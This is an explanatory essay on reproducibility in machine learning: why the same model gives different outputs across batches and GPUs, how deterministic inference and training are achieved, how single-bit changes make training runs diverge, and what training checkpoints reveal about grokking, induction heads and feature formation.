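The fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Engineers call GPU code that does this batch-invariant. When Thinking Machines used it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The code is slower because it can't divide the work in the fastest way for each batch. Generating 1,000 short texts with a smaller model took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some improvements.

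SGLang got a deterministic mode within two weeks. In LMSYS's tests, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in the normal mode but only one in the deterministic mode, which took 34 per cent longer on average. vLLM, another widely used serving program, also has a deterministic mode, which is still in beta but runs on chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*.

The slowdown can be much greater than 34 per cent. Zhao and colleagues, who tested much larger models, found that batch-invariant code reduced the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74 per cent. In SGLang, one user's need for an exact rerun can also slow down everyone else's requests. Gond and colleagues measured a server producing 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 had to be deterministic, the whole batch had to use the slower code, and output fell to 415 tokens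 per second.

Both teams looked for faster methods. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast code but add dummy entries to each batch while the model is generating text, so that the batch size stays constant. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text normally, then recompute recent tokens in groups of a fixed size and discard any that don't match. More than half of the requests needed no correction. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes DeepSeek's latest open-weight family, reports batch-invariant code for the whole model with minimal loss of speed, and *Detent* (2026) claims "near-stock speed" in its title. These are the developers' own claims, but if they hold up, loss of speed will soon be a weak excuse for not offering exact reruns.

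A mode labelled deterministic may not be deterministic for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang by comparing the complete list of next-token scores, bit by bit, across runs that should have agreed. They changed the batch, split the prompt differently, and let the server reuse stored results from earlier requests. The table shows how many of 784 comparisons matched exactly. FlashAttention 3 and Triton are two versions of the code for the attention layers.

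| Serving program and attention code | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

A mismatch in the last bit usually leaves the chosen token unchanged, and Qin and colleagues don't claim that every mismatch is a bug. Gemma 3 is also not among the models on which vLLM has verified its mode. Still, people who need exact reruns should test their own combination of model and settings.

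Vosti, the team's own serving program, has a machine-checked proof that batching, scheduling and stored results cannot change the scores. The proof assumes, among other things, that the compiler works correctly, and it covers only one fixed configuration on a single GPU.

### Moving to another machine

Changing the GPU is harder to compensate for than changing the batch. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on three generations of NVIDIA chips at temperature zero. Depending on the model and the test, 31 to 100 per cent of problems produced different text on at least two of the chips. Different chips use different code for the same multiplication. They also have special circuits for multiplying matrices. The internal rounding in these circuits varies between generations, and NVIDIA does not officially document them.

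Storing the weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32, as Yuan and colleagues had proposed, reduced the differences to at most about 0.5 per cent of problems. Cooper and colleagues found that, near a tie, reducing rounding noise tenfold reduces flips only about tenfold, so higher precision makes flips rarer but never eliminates them.

Their own method fixes the order of additions in most of the network's calculations and avoids the special circuits. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, all three chips produced identical texts. In the twelfth, the texts for one problem differed by one token, which did not affect the final answer. They traced the difference to the attention code, which they had not modified. Whether the method would give identical results on another manufacturer's chips is still an open question.

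### Hosted models

Someone who runs an open-weight model can control all these conditions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that identical inputs gave bitwise identical results once the researchers fixed the GPU model, the software versions, the number format with its matching GPU code, and the number of GPUs sharing each calculation. Customers of a closed service usually don't know any of these. Zhao and colleagues cite score gaps of up to 70 per cent between the best and worst of repeated runs on hosted models, even with settings that should have made the runs identical.

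The company can also replace the weights, edit the hidden instructions it adds to every prompt, or move the model to different hardware without changing the name users see. If an answer changes, an outsider can't easily tell whether the cause was an update, a rounding difference or a random draw. Some companies let developers request a dated version of a model, which helps until the company retires that version. After that, outsiders can't rerun it, even if they kept careful records.

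Even the prompt can change unnoticed. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the model's instructions. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests past midnight, up to 37.6 per cent of prompts appeared to give different results on different GPUs, although none would have with a fixed date. A complete record therefore has to include the exact prompt the model received, along with everything else in this table.

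| What to record | Can the user of a closed service record it? |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, with hidden instructions, dates and search results | only the parts she can see |
| The exact weights and their number format | usually only the name or version of the model |
| The temperature, other sampling settings and seed | only if the service reveals them |
| The versions of the serving program and GPU code | no |
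| The type of GPU, and how many share the model | no |
| The batch, or the use of a deterministic mode | no |
| The answer, ideally with the scores for each token | the text, and sometimes a few scores |

### What an identical rerun is good for

If an auditor reruns a recorded computation and gets the same bits, she has good evidence that the operator ran the recorded model on the recorded input. Banks, hospitals and law firms may have to reproduce a model's exact response for an audit, and software developers need repeatable outputs to tell whether a change to their code has broken something.

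Exact reruns also make it easier to isolate the effect of a change. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether an applicant's name affects a model's advice on a loan. She changes only the name and runs the model again. If the answer sometimes changes even when the prompt doesn't, she will need many runs to separate the effect of the name from the noise. With exact reruns, one pair of runs is enough to show that the new name changed this particular answer. It doesn't prove a general bias, since almost any edit could have changed the answer if two answers were nearly tied. Researchers who change a network's activations to see what those activations do also need a stable baseline.

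A repeatable answer can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that always returned zeros would be deterministic. Repeating an answer also doesn't explain it. Rounding explains why eight of 1,000 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "New York City" while the other 992 gave "Queens, New York", but not why the model scored the two continuations so closely that rounding could change the answer.

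## Can the same model be trained twice?

Training changes the weights at every step, so a rounding difference in one step affects all the later ones. This makes a training run harder to repeat than an answer from a trained model.

The answer also depends on what counts as the same model. An engineer who retrains a model might want a file that is identical down to the last bit, or she might accept a model that gets the same test scores. Or she might need one that behaves the same on every input even if its weights differ, like the rescaled exclusive-or network earlier. An identical file meets all three standards, provided she runs both copies under the same conditions. Equal scores don't guarantee the same behaviour, since two models can both score 90 per cent while getting different questions wrong.

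### Getting identical weights

Most researchers don't try to reproduce a trained model bit for bit. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) shows what careful practice usually looks like. The researchers fixed the seeds, the exact data, the type of GPU and the versions of all 129 software packages. They still didn't claim that a rerun would produce an identical model, because some GPU operations don't always return the same result. Instead, they trained with three seeds and looked for effects that appeared with all three.

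The remaining differences can be noticeable. In the experiments behind *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), reruns of one configuration with the same seed ended with losses up to about 0.02 apart, a difference of about 2 per cent in the typical probability of the correct token. In less stable setups, rounding could determine whether a run stalled.

Like serving programs, training software often has a deterministic mode, but it guarantees the same result only on the same machine. According to *DASH* (2026), bitwise identical training is increasingly standard in industry, because engineers need it to find out why a run failed or whether a design change helped. Deterministic training is slower, however. The deterministic mode of FlashAttention 3 can reduce throughput by up to 37.9 per cent, though the scheduling that *DASH* proposes makes the gradient part of the attention calculation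 up to 1.28 times faster.

Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a language model trains on scored answers that it generated itself. One program usually generates the answers and another updates the weights, and the two can compute different probabilities for the same token. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents GPU code that makes these probabilities match bit for bit, even when the two programs split the model across different numbers of GPUs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem", though it bases this mainly on work on running models rather than training them.

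A deterministic mode doesn't help an auditor who uses a different type of GPU. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, imagine a client who pays a company to train a model and later suspects it of adding bad data. An auditor retrains the model to check. To remove the differences between GPUs, the company and the auditor both calculate with extra digits, then round the results. This usually works, but if one GPU gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to a whole number gives 2 and 3. The company therefore records which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

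Both sides also keep short fingerprints of the weights at each checkpoint. If the final fingerprints differ, they find the first mismatch by repeatedly halving the interval, so 1,000 checkpoints need about ten comparisons. The method reproduced training exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU, for an image network with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The main alternative is a cryptographic proof of correct training, but Srivastava and colleagues cite a recent system that needed 22 minutes for one batch of 16 inputs.

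*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeatable run more than ten times larger, for a language model with 1.6 billion weights. The team works for Gensyn, which wants to train models on a network of strangers' computers and so has a commercial interest in checking the results. Their arithmetic code gives the same bits on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. The table shows what they had to fix.

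| Ingredient | Why it can differ | What Open-1B does |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | the same seed gives different numbers on different chips | computes each number directly from the seed and its position in the series |
| Data order | most programs order the batches differently if the number of GPUs changes | uses a single sequence of text that doesn't depend on the machines |
| Software | a compiler may round once or twice when calculating *a* × *b* + *c* | always rounds twice |
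| Hardware | Apple GPUs turn the very smallest numbers into zero, but NVIDIA GPUs normally keep them | turns them into zero everywhere |
| Parallel layout | GPUs that share the work may combine their sums in a different order | fixes the order |

Anyone can replay a single training step on one machine and compare the result with the published one. Replaying the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so Gensyn relies on many volunteers to check different steps. Outsiders will have verified the whole run only when volunteers have checked every step. Gensyn calls Open-1B the first fully auditable language model. It is far smaller than the leading models, and fixing the order of additions slows training down, so it is unclear whether a developer would accept the slowdown at full scale.

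### How one bit leads to a different model

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, showed that a tiny change can make two training runs diverge. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and controlled every source of randomness. Then they trained it again after changing one weight by a single bit, the smallest change a computer can make, which might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. The accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three.

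By the end, the two models' scores were close again, at 90.0 and 90.12 per cent, but their answers still differed. The researchers repeated the experiment 100 times, changing a different weight each time, and pairs of the resulting models disagreed on an average of 10.6 per cent of the test images. Models that started from completely different random weights disagreed on 10.7 per cent. The researchers found a similar effect on ImageNet and a smaller one on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

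| Images | Accuracy | Standard deviation across runs | Disagreement with all randomness varied | Disagreement with one bit changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.26 points | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| ImageNet | 71.9% | 0.10 points | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| MNIST | 99.1% | 0.05 points | 0.56% | 0.30% |

On ImageNet, the models' accuracy varied by about a tenth of a percentage point, but two of them gave different labels to a fifth of the photographs. Any source of randomness that changes the weights at all, including rounding on the GPU, can have an effect of this size. A small language model showed the same pattern.

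A difference in one weight spreads because the gradient for each weight depends on the current values of the others. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one bit in linear models, which have no hidden layer, didn't alter any test predictions. The loss of a linear model has one minimum value, and with suitable settings every run reaches it. Adding one hidden layer was enough to make training unstable, since the loss can then have many separate local minima.

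Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, checked whether the two runs end up in different valleys. They trained an image network up to a chosen moment, copied it, changed one copy slightly, and finished training both with the same batches and random choices. Then they measured the loss at points on the straight line between the two networks' final weights. If the loss rises along that line, there is a barrier between the two networks.

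At the start of training, changing one weight was enough to produce a barrier. When the researchers made small changes just 0.5 per cent of the way through training, the barriers were much lower. After the halfway point, only a change about a tenth the size of the initial weights produced a barrier. The researchers tried reordering the neurons of one network to match the other, in case the networks differed only in that order. This didn't lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions. A wider, shallower network whose learning rate rose more gradually was less sensitive, but no setting they tried removed the sensitivity at the start.

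Summers and Dinneen had concluded that the beginning of training isn't especially sensitive, because their results varied almost as much when they introduced randomness only after 50 of the 500 passes. This is probably because they then kept the randomness on until the end, whereas Kwok and colleagues changed the weights only once. So training is most sensitive to a single tiny change during its first steps, but repeated small changes that start much later can still make two runs diverge. Longer training doesn't always reduce sensitivity, since some language models became more sensitive during fine-tuning if they had been pretrained for longer.

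### Same scores, different answers

For language models, the best public evidence comes from Pythia, the fully open family described earlier. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed changed only the initial weights and how the program shuffled documents and packed them into batches.

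Many of the results varied little with the seed. Models of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests and improved at about the same points in training. Their activations also contained similar amounts of information about grammar and meaning, such as which words were nouns or names.

Their answers to individual questions agreed much less. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

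kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Between models trained with different seeds, it settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agreed on 62.5 per cent. Results on tests of gender bias also varied a lot between seeds, but the researchers suspect this was mostly because the tests are unreliable.

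In two of the 50 runs, both among the ten at the largest size, the loss suddenly spiked and accuracy fell. Someone who had trained only one of these two models would have misjudged the training recipe. Statistics computed from the weights began to look unusual long before accuracy fell, but the researchers needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a model's final performance reliably. Because both failures were at the largest size and today's leading models are far larger, these results are weak evidence that seeds matter as little in those models.

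Even models that agree on every test question can differ elsewhere. Here is another network for exclusive or:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Like the first network, it gets all four rows of the earlier table right. But for the inputs 0.5 and 0.5 it outputs 0, where the first network outputs 1, and for 2 and 1 it outputs 1, where the first outputs −1. The four rows give no reason to prefer either network. Researchers call this problem underspecification. The training data and the test don't determine which of several models we get, and those models may behave differently under other conditions. For instance, two models could do equally well on X-rays from one hospital but differ on images from another hospital's scanner. The best-known study of the problem is D'Amour and colleagues (2020), which van der Wal and colleagues cite as evidence that slight changes in the starting conditions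 can have substantial effects.

### Does sensitivity put training beyond understanding?

Søgaard attributes training-opacity to training on small batches in a particular order. He argues that even a network with two weights is training-opaque, because thousands of examples may have changed each weight and the program usually doesn't record their order. He doesn't consider the ID5R method opaque, even though it learns from one example at a time, because it always produces the same decision tree whatever the order. On his account, training in small steps causes opacity only if different orders aren't guaranteed to lead to the same result.

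Part of this argument depends on missing records, which a project like Open-1B can supply, but for a large network the records aren't enough. Søgaard compares asking how a network got its weights to asking how someone became the person they are now, and estimates that a summary of the training history would have to cover at least *m* × *n*² interactions for *m* batches and *n* weights. For Open-1B, *n*² is about 2.6 billion billion interactions per batch, compared with four for a network with two weights. If the order of the batches was saved, someone could plot the path of those two weights on a sheet of paper and mark the batches that moved them most. This suggests that size also contributes to training-opacity, although Søgaard's giant naive Bayes model shows that size isn't enough on its own.

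Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, ask more broadly why we don't understand how weights develop during training. They compare training to complex systems in nature and name three causes:

- **Sensitivity to the initial weights.** They mean the method for choosing the weights more than the exact values. In one study they cite, a network learned successfully with one method and failed to learn with another.
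- **Feedback.** Each weight's update depends on all the current weights, and each update changes the gradient for the next step. This makes it hard to find a usable formula for how the weights will develop, so researchers have to run experiments and generalise from them.
- **Sensitivity to the data and their order.** In another study, a change to one training image that nobody could see flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

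They argue that removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be irreducible. They don't attribute it to a lack of access. Anyone with the code, data and settings has a complete description of the training process, which scientists studying natural systems never have. But researchers often can't predict even roughly what a choice will do without running the training. *The Opacity of Descent* similarly argues that we can't foresee what kind of solution training will find and can understand it only afterwards. But if we can understand it afterwards, this limits prediction more than understanding.

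Weather is the classic example of a system in which small differences grow. Stein and Raidl also give a much simpler one, a formula that biologists use for the size of a population from one generation to the next:

new *x* = 4 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

If *x* starts at 0.51, it is about 0.53 after ten steps. If it starts at 0.52, it is about 0.996. A system this sensitive can still have regularities that people understand. The formula fits on one line, and mathematicians can prove that, from almost any starting point, *x* is below 0.25 a third of the time in the long run. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Oslo on a particular day next January, but we know that January will be colder than July and why.

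Training appears to have such regularities. In the Pythia runs, a model's answer to one question is like the weather on one day, and the average accuracy is like the climate. The comparison isn't exact, because forecasters can't measure the whole atmosphere, whereas developers know every initial weight and can replay the run if they fix enough details. Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between two runs didn't grow exponentially, as small errors do in the standard mathematical account of chaos.

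A more important difference is that we can explain the seasons by the tilt of the Earth, while researchers learned that Pythia's accuracy is stable by training it ten times. They don't have an equally good theory of which properties will be stable and why. Neither sensitivity nor feedback shows that such a theory is impossible. In one of Stein and Raidl's own examples of feedback, the numbers of predators and prey affect each hunt, and each hunt affects the numbers. Biologists can't write a useful formula for every animal, but they can write equations for the two populations. Stein and Raidl suggest looking for a similarly coarse description of training. Their claim about irreducible opacity is therefore most convincing for the paths of individual weights and much less convincing for the overall behaviour of a network.

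### What a second copy can show

A bit-identical copy is strong evidence that the published recipe produced the published weights. If the developer had secretly added documents to the training data, retraining on the published data would produce different weights. An approximate copy is weaker evidence. A few added examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a certain input, and a check that tolerates small differences could miss it. But if the harmful examples are in the published data, even a bit-identical copy won't expose them, because it will have the same backdoor.

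Training a model several times with different random seeds helps to show which behaviours come from the data and training method and which are particular to one run. Suppose a bank trains ten loan models that differ only in their seeds, and all of them reject about 30 per cent of applicants. That rejection rate comes from the data and the method. If seven of the models reject a particular applicant and three accept her, the data and method don't fully explain her rejection, because they also produced models that accepted her. To explain the decision, the bank would have to examine the model it used.

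## What do checkpoints reveal about how a model learned?

Training a model ten times shows what varies between runs. Researchers use checkpoints to find out what happened during a single run. Each checkpoint is a complete working network, so they can study it the same way as the finished model.

### Testing, rewinding and retraining

The simplest way to find out when a model learned to do something is to give every checkpoint the same test. If the model fails at step 1,000 and passes at step 2,000, it acquired the ability somewhere in between. The same method can show when an internal part formed, provided someone knows how to detect it.

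Researchers can also return to an earlier checkpoint, change one thing and train again. For example, they might leave out some documents or double the learning rate. If the ability then fails to appear, and rounding and random choices are under control, the change is the cause. Kwok and colleagues' experiments with altered copies worked this way. Researchers can't draw such a causal conclusion from a series of test scores, because many things change in a network at the same time.

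Checkpoints leave out the updates made between saves. Pythia's developers released 154 checkpoints from a run of 143,000 steps, an average of about one for every 930 updates. Someone could recover the missing steps exactly by restarting from a checkpoint, but they would need the code, the data order, a deterministic setup and the running averages that most training programs keep for each weight. Even a complete record would show only that, for example, a weight went from 0.31 to 0.29 because of the gradient for that batch. It wouldn't show what the change contributed to the model's abilities.

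### Addition on a circle

The clearest example of a learning history comes from a tiny one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* to add modulo 113, where numbers start again at 0 after 112. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13, because the ordinary sum is 126 and 126 − 113 = 13.

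The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply, to nearly 100 per cent, only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the finished weights how the network adds. It places the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by adding their angles. The number *a* has the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. The first layer turns each number into the sine and cosine of its angle. The middle layers then combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:

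cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) × cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) × sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) × cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) × sin(*wb*)

Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) × cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) × sin(*wc*)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, but with a single circle some wrong answers come close. For 55 + 71, when *k* is 14, the right answer, 13, scores 1 and the wrong answer 21 scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, 13 gets a total of 5. The scores for 21 are 0.998, −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418, which add up to 1.4.

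To check this account, the researchers replaced neurons with the formulas. They did this for the 433 of the hidden layer's 512 neurons that closely followed a simple formula for a single circle, and the loss rose by 3 per cent with no effect on accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing everything else improved it, lowering the loss by 70 per cent.

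### Gradual change before a sudden jump

Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they defined two progress measures to track how much the network had used them at earlier points in training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores, so it falls as the circular method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those five are removed. It stays low if the network has memorised the answers and rises as it comes to depend on the circular method.

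| Epochs | Training loss | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, ordinary test scores showed no progress, even though the network was building the circular method and starting to use it even for pairs it had already memorised. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains in its summary of the experiment that accuracy on new pairs stayed low because the memorised solution was still interfering. Accuracy jumped when that interference disappeared.

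Weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removed the memorised answers once the circular method worked well. This happened because the circular method needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never learned to solve new examples. With enough training data, networks learned to solve them without a delay.

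Later researchers tested this idea of two competing solutions. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the idea correctly predicted that networks could also lose the general solution after learning it, or learn it only partly. Other researchers were able to induce or prevent grokking by controlling the size of the initial weights. We can therefore use this explanation to identify what would have made the run go differently, as well as to divide it into phases.

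It is seriously limited, however, because nobody could have calculated the restricted loss at epoch 5,000 without knowing which five frequencies the finished network would use. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't predict when a jump will happen. We know the algorithm, but according to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), explaining equally well how training produces it is an open problem. The phases in the table don't explain, for instance, why the network ended up with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 rather than five others.

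### Same task, different algorithms

Other networks learn the same task differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. Their standard transformer added angles as described above, a method they call the Clock algorithm. A similar transformer, in which attention gave every position the same weight, also reached perfect accuracy but used a different method, which they call the Pizza algorithm.

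This algorithm takes the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all come to 4 o'clock, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line from 2 to 8. Every answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. But the midpoint of opposite numbers, like 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. The network solves this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another. The network was right for 32.8 per cent of pairs with one circle but 91.4 per cent with three.

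Both networks get every answer right, so accuracy can't be used to tell the two algorithms apart. But the Pizza score has an extra factor, |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, so it depends on how far apart the two numbers are as well as on their sum. When the researchers kept one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the second network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

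Strengthening attention made networks switch fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks learned neither. Of those that reached perfect accuracy, only 34 per cent with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left most of the other solutions for future work.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims in its title to have found something that these solutions share. Both claims could be true, because two procedures with different steps can still count as the same algorithm when described more abstractly. The steps matter for predicting where a particular network will make mistakes. With only one circle, the Pizza network fails on opposite numbers, while the Clock network doesn't. An explanation of one network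 therefore needs checking before anyone applies it to another, even if both have the same task and score.

### Induction heads

Nobody has worked out a whole language model in this way, but researchers have found a part that also appears quite suddenly during training. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each with its own weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the score of B.

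This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position. The induction head can then find a position right after an earlier copy of the current token and raise the score of the token there. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic illustrate the effect with the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Once induction heads had formed, the model was much better at finishing the word "Dursleys", which occurs several times. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

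The team analysed 34 models over the course of training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which for large models is the first 1 or 2 per cent of training. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The team measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, which rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. The overall loss normally falls more and more slowly, but in this period it briefly fell faster, which left a visible bump in the loss curve.

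This evidence is correlational. Induction heads might have caused the improvement, or the models might have learned a more general way of combining layers that produced both the heads and the improvement. The researchers had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, so a coincidence in timing would be less surprising there.

Two experiments provide better evidence. In one, the researchers changed the architecture so that every head could use information about the previous token without help from another head. One-layer models, which normally don't show the improvement, then showed it, and deeper models showed it earlier. In the other, they removed heads from small trained models. In models with only attention layers, almost all of the ability to learn from earlier text depended on induction heads. The researchers didn't try this with their largest models, and they rated their evidence for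 those models as weaker.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models with only attention layers | Small standard models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to the improvement | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

For large models, the checkpoints only make it plausible that induction heads explain how language models learn from a prompt, though people often cite this work as showing it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) adds causal evidence, but again from small transformers on an artificial task. There too, the loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed. When the researchers cut the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output but left the induction heads working, accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points.

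### Following features through training

An attention head has a fixed place in the architecture, so researchers can find the same head in every checkpoint. A feature, a property of the input that the network represents, is harder to follow because its direction among the activations can change between checkpoints. To track features, some researchers now use a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A crosscoder uses one dictionary for several checkpoints and gives each feature a separate strength at each one. If a feature's strength is near zero until step 1,000 and then grows, the feature probably emerged around then.

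*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, one with 160 million weights and one with 6.9 billion. In the first steps, the models mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow each other. Most features began to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the previous token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. More complex features tended to form later, although the correlation between complexity and timing was moderate (0.31 in a sample of 100).

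The researchers also linked features to subject-verb agreement. In "The teachers near the desk are", for example, the verb has to agree with "teachers", not "desk". The features for plural nouns appeared before the features for phrases like "near the desk", and the features that mattered most changed during training. At each checkpoint, a few tens of features were enough to disrupt or restore performance.

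Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used only four checkpoints per model but compared three model families: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion weights. To show when a feature mattered, they estimated its effect on grammatical tasks at each checkpoint and divided by the total:

share at checkpoint *i* = |effect at *i*| / sum of |effects| at all the checkpoints compared

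Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50 to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. After a billion tokens, the important features included one for the word ending "-ans", as in "vans". By 4 billion, they included one for plural nouns that refer to people. The features kept changing until the end of training, at 286 billion tokens, although accuracy had stopped improving long before. One feature for "man" had a share of 0.52 at 1 billion tokens, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.46 at 286 billion, so it nearly stopped mattering and then became important again. In BLOOM, separate features for different languages often merged into shared ones, though less so for Hindi and Arabic.

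Bayazit and colleagues warn that their choice of checkpoints can affect such findings. If they had compared only the first and last of those three checkpoints, the "man" feature would have looked stable. They also labelled the features by hand, which involves some judgement, and the effects they estimated may not be causal.

A newer study tests whether a feature's history matters by removing features. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) followed features through seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models. They found about 50 features in each model that persisted through most of training, and more than half of these were already present at step 1,000. In the smaller model, removing all the persistent features raised the loss by 0.90. Removing a similar number of features that ranked equally high in the researchers' hierarchy but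 hadn't lasted as long raised it by 0.57, and removing features at the bottom of the hierarchy had almost no effect.

Results from the larger model support this only partly. The long-lived features again mattered most (0.52), but features at the bottom (0.24) mattered more than the shorter-lived ones higher up (0.14). In the smaller model, the margins of error for 0.90 and 0.57 overlap.

Replacing the direction in which each long-lived feature affects the network with its direction at step 1,000 raised the loss about as much as removing the features. So what these features respond to is largely settled early, but the network learns how to use them much later.

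### When did the model learn it?

When an ability appears in training depends on how researchers measure it. Ge and colleagues' induction features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000 of Pythia's training, which is about 20 to 200 billion tokens at about 2 million tokens per step. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The two studies used different models and data, but they also defined induction differently. Olsson and colleagues tested whether attention heads continue random repeated sequences, while Ge and colleagues looked for features in one layer that respond to repetition in ordinary text.

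A model's answers can be misleading about when it learned something. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the readout, the last set of weights, which turns activations into a score for each token. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 wrongly scored "is" higher than "are". Combining the same activations with the readout from the end of training made "are" score higher. The network already represented the plural, but its own readout didn't yet use it, so someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that it hadn't learned the plural.

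He and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. With a faster readout, the correct answers caught up with the internal information sooner, and the final loss hardly changed. They trained each model only once, but this kind of experiment can show why an ability appeared when it did.

Information can also be present in the activations without affecting the output. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), which covers eight checkpoints at each of six model sizes, reports that representations become readable before they affect the output. An ability therefore has at least three possible dates: when researchers can detect the relevant information, when changing that information changes the output, and when the model starts getting the answers right.

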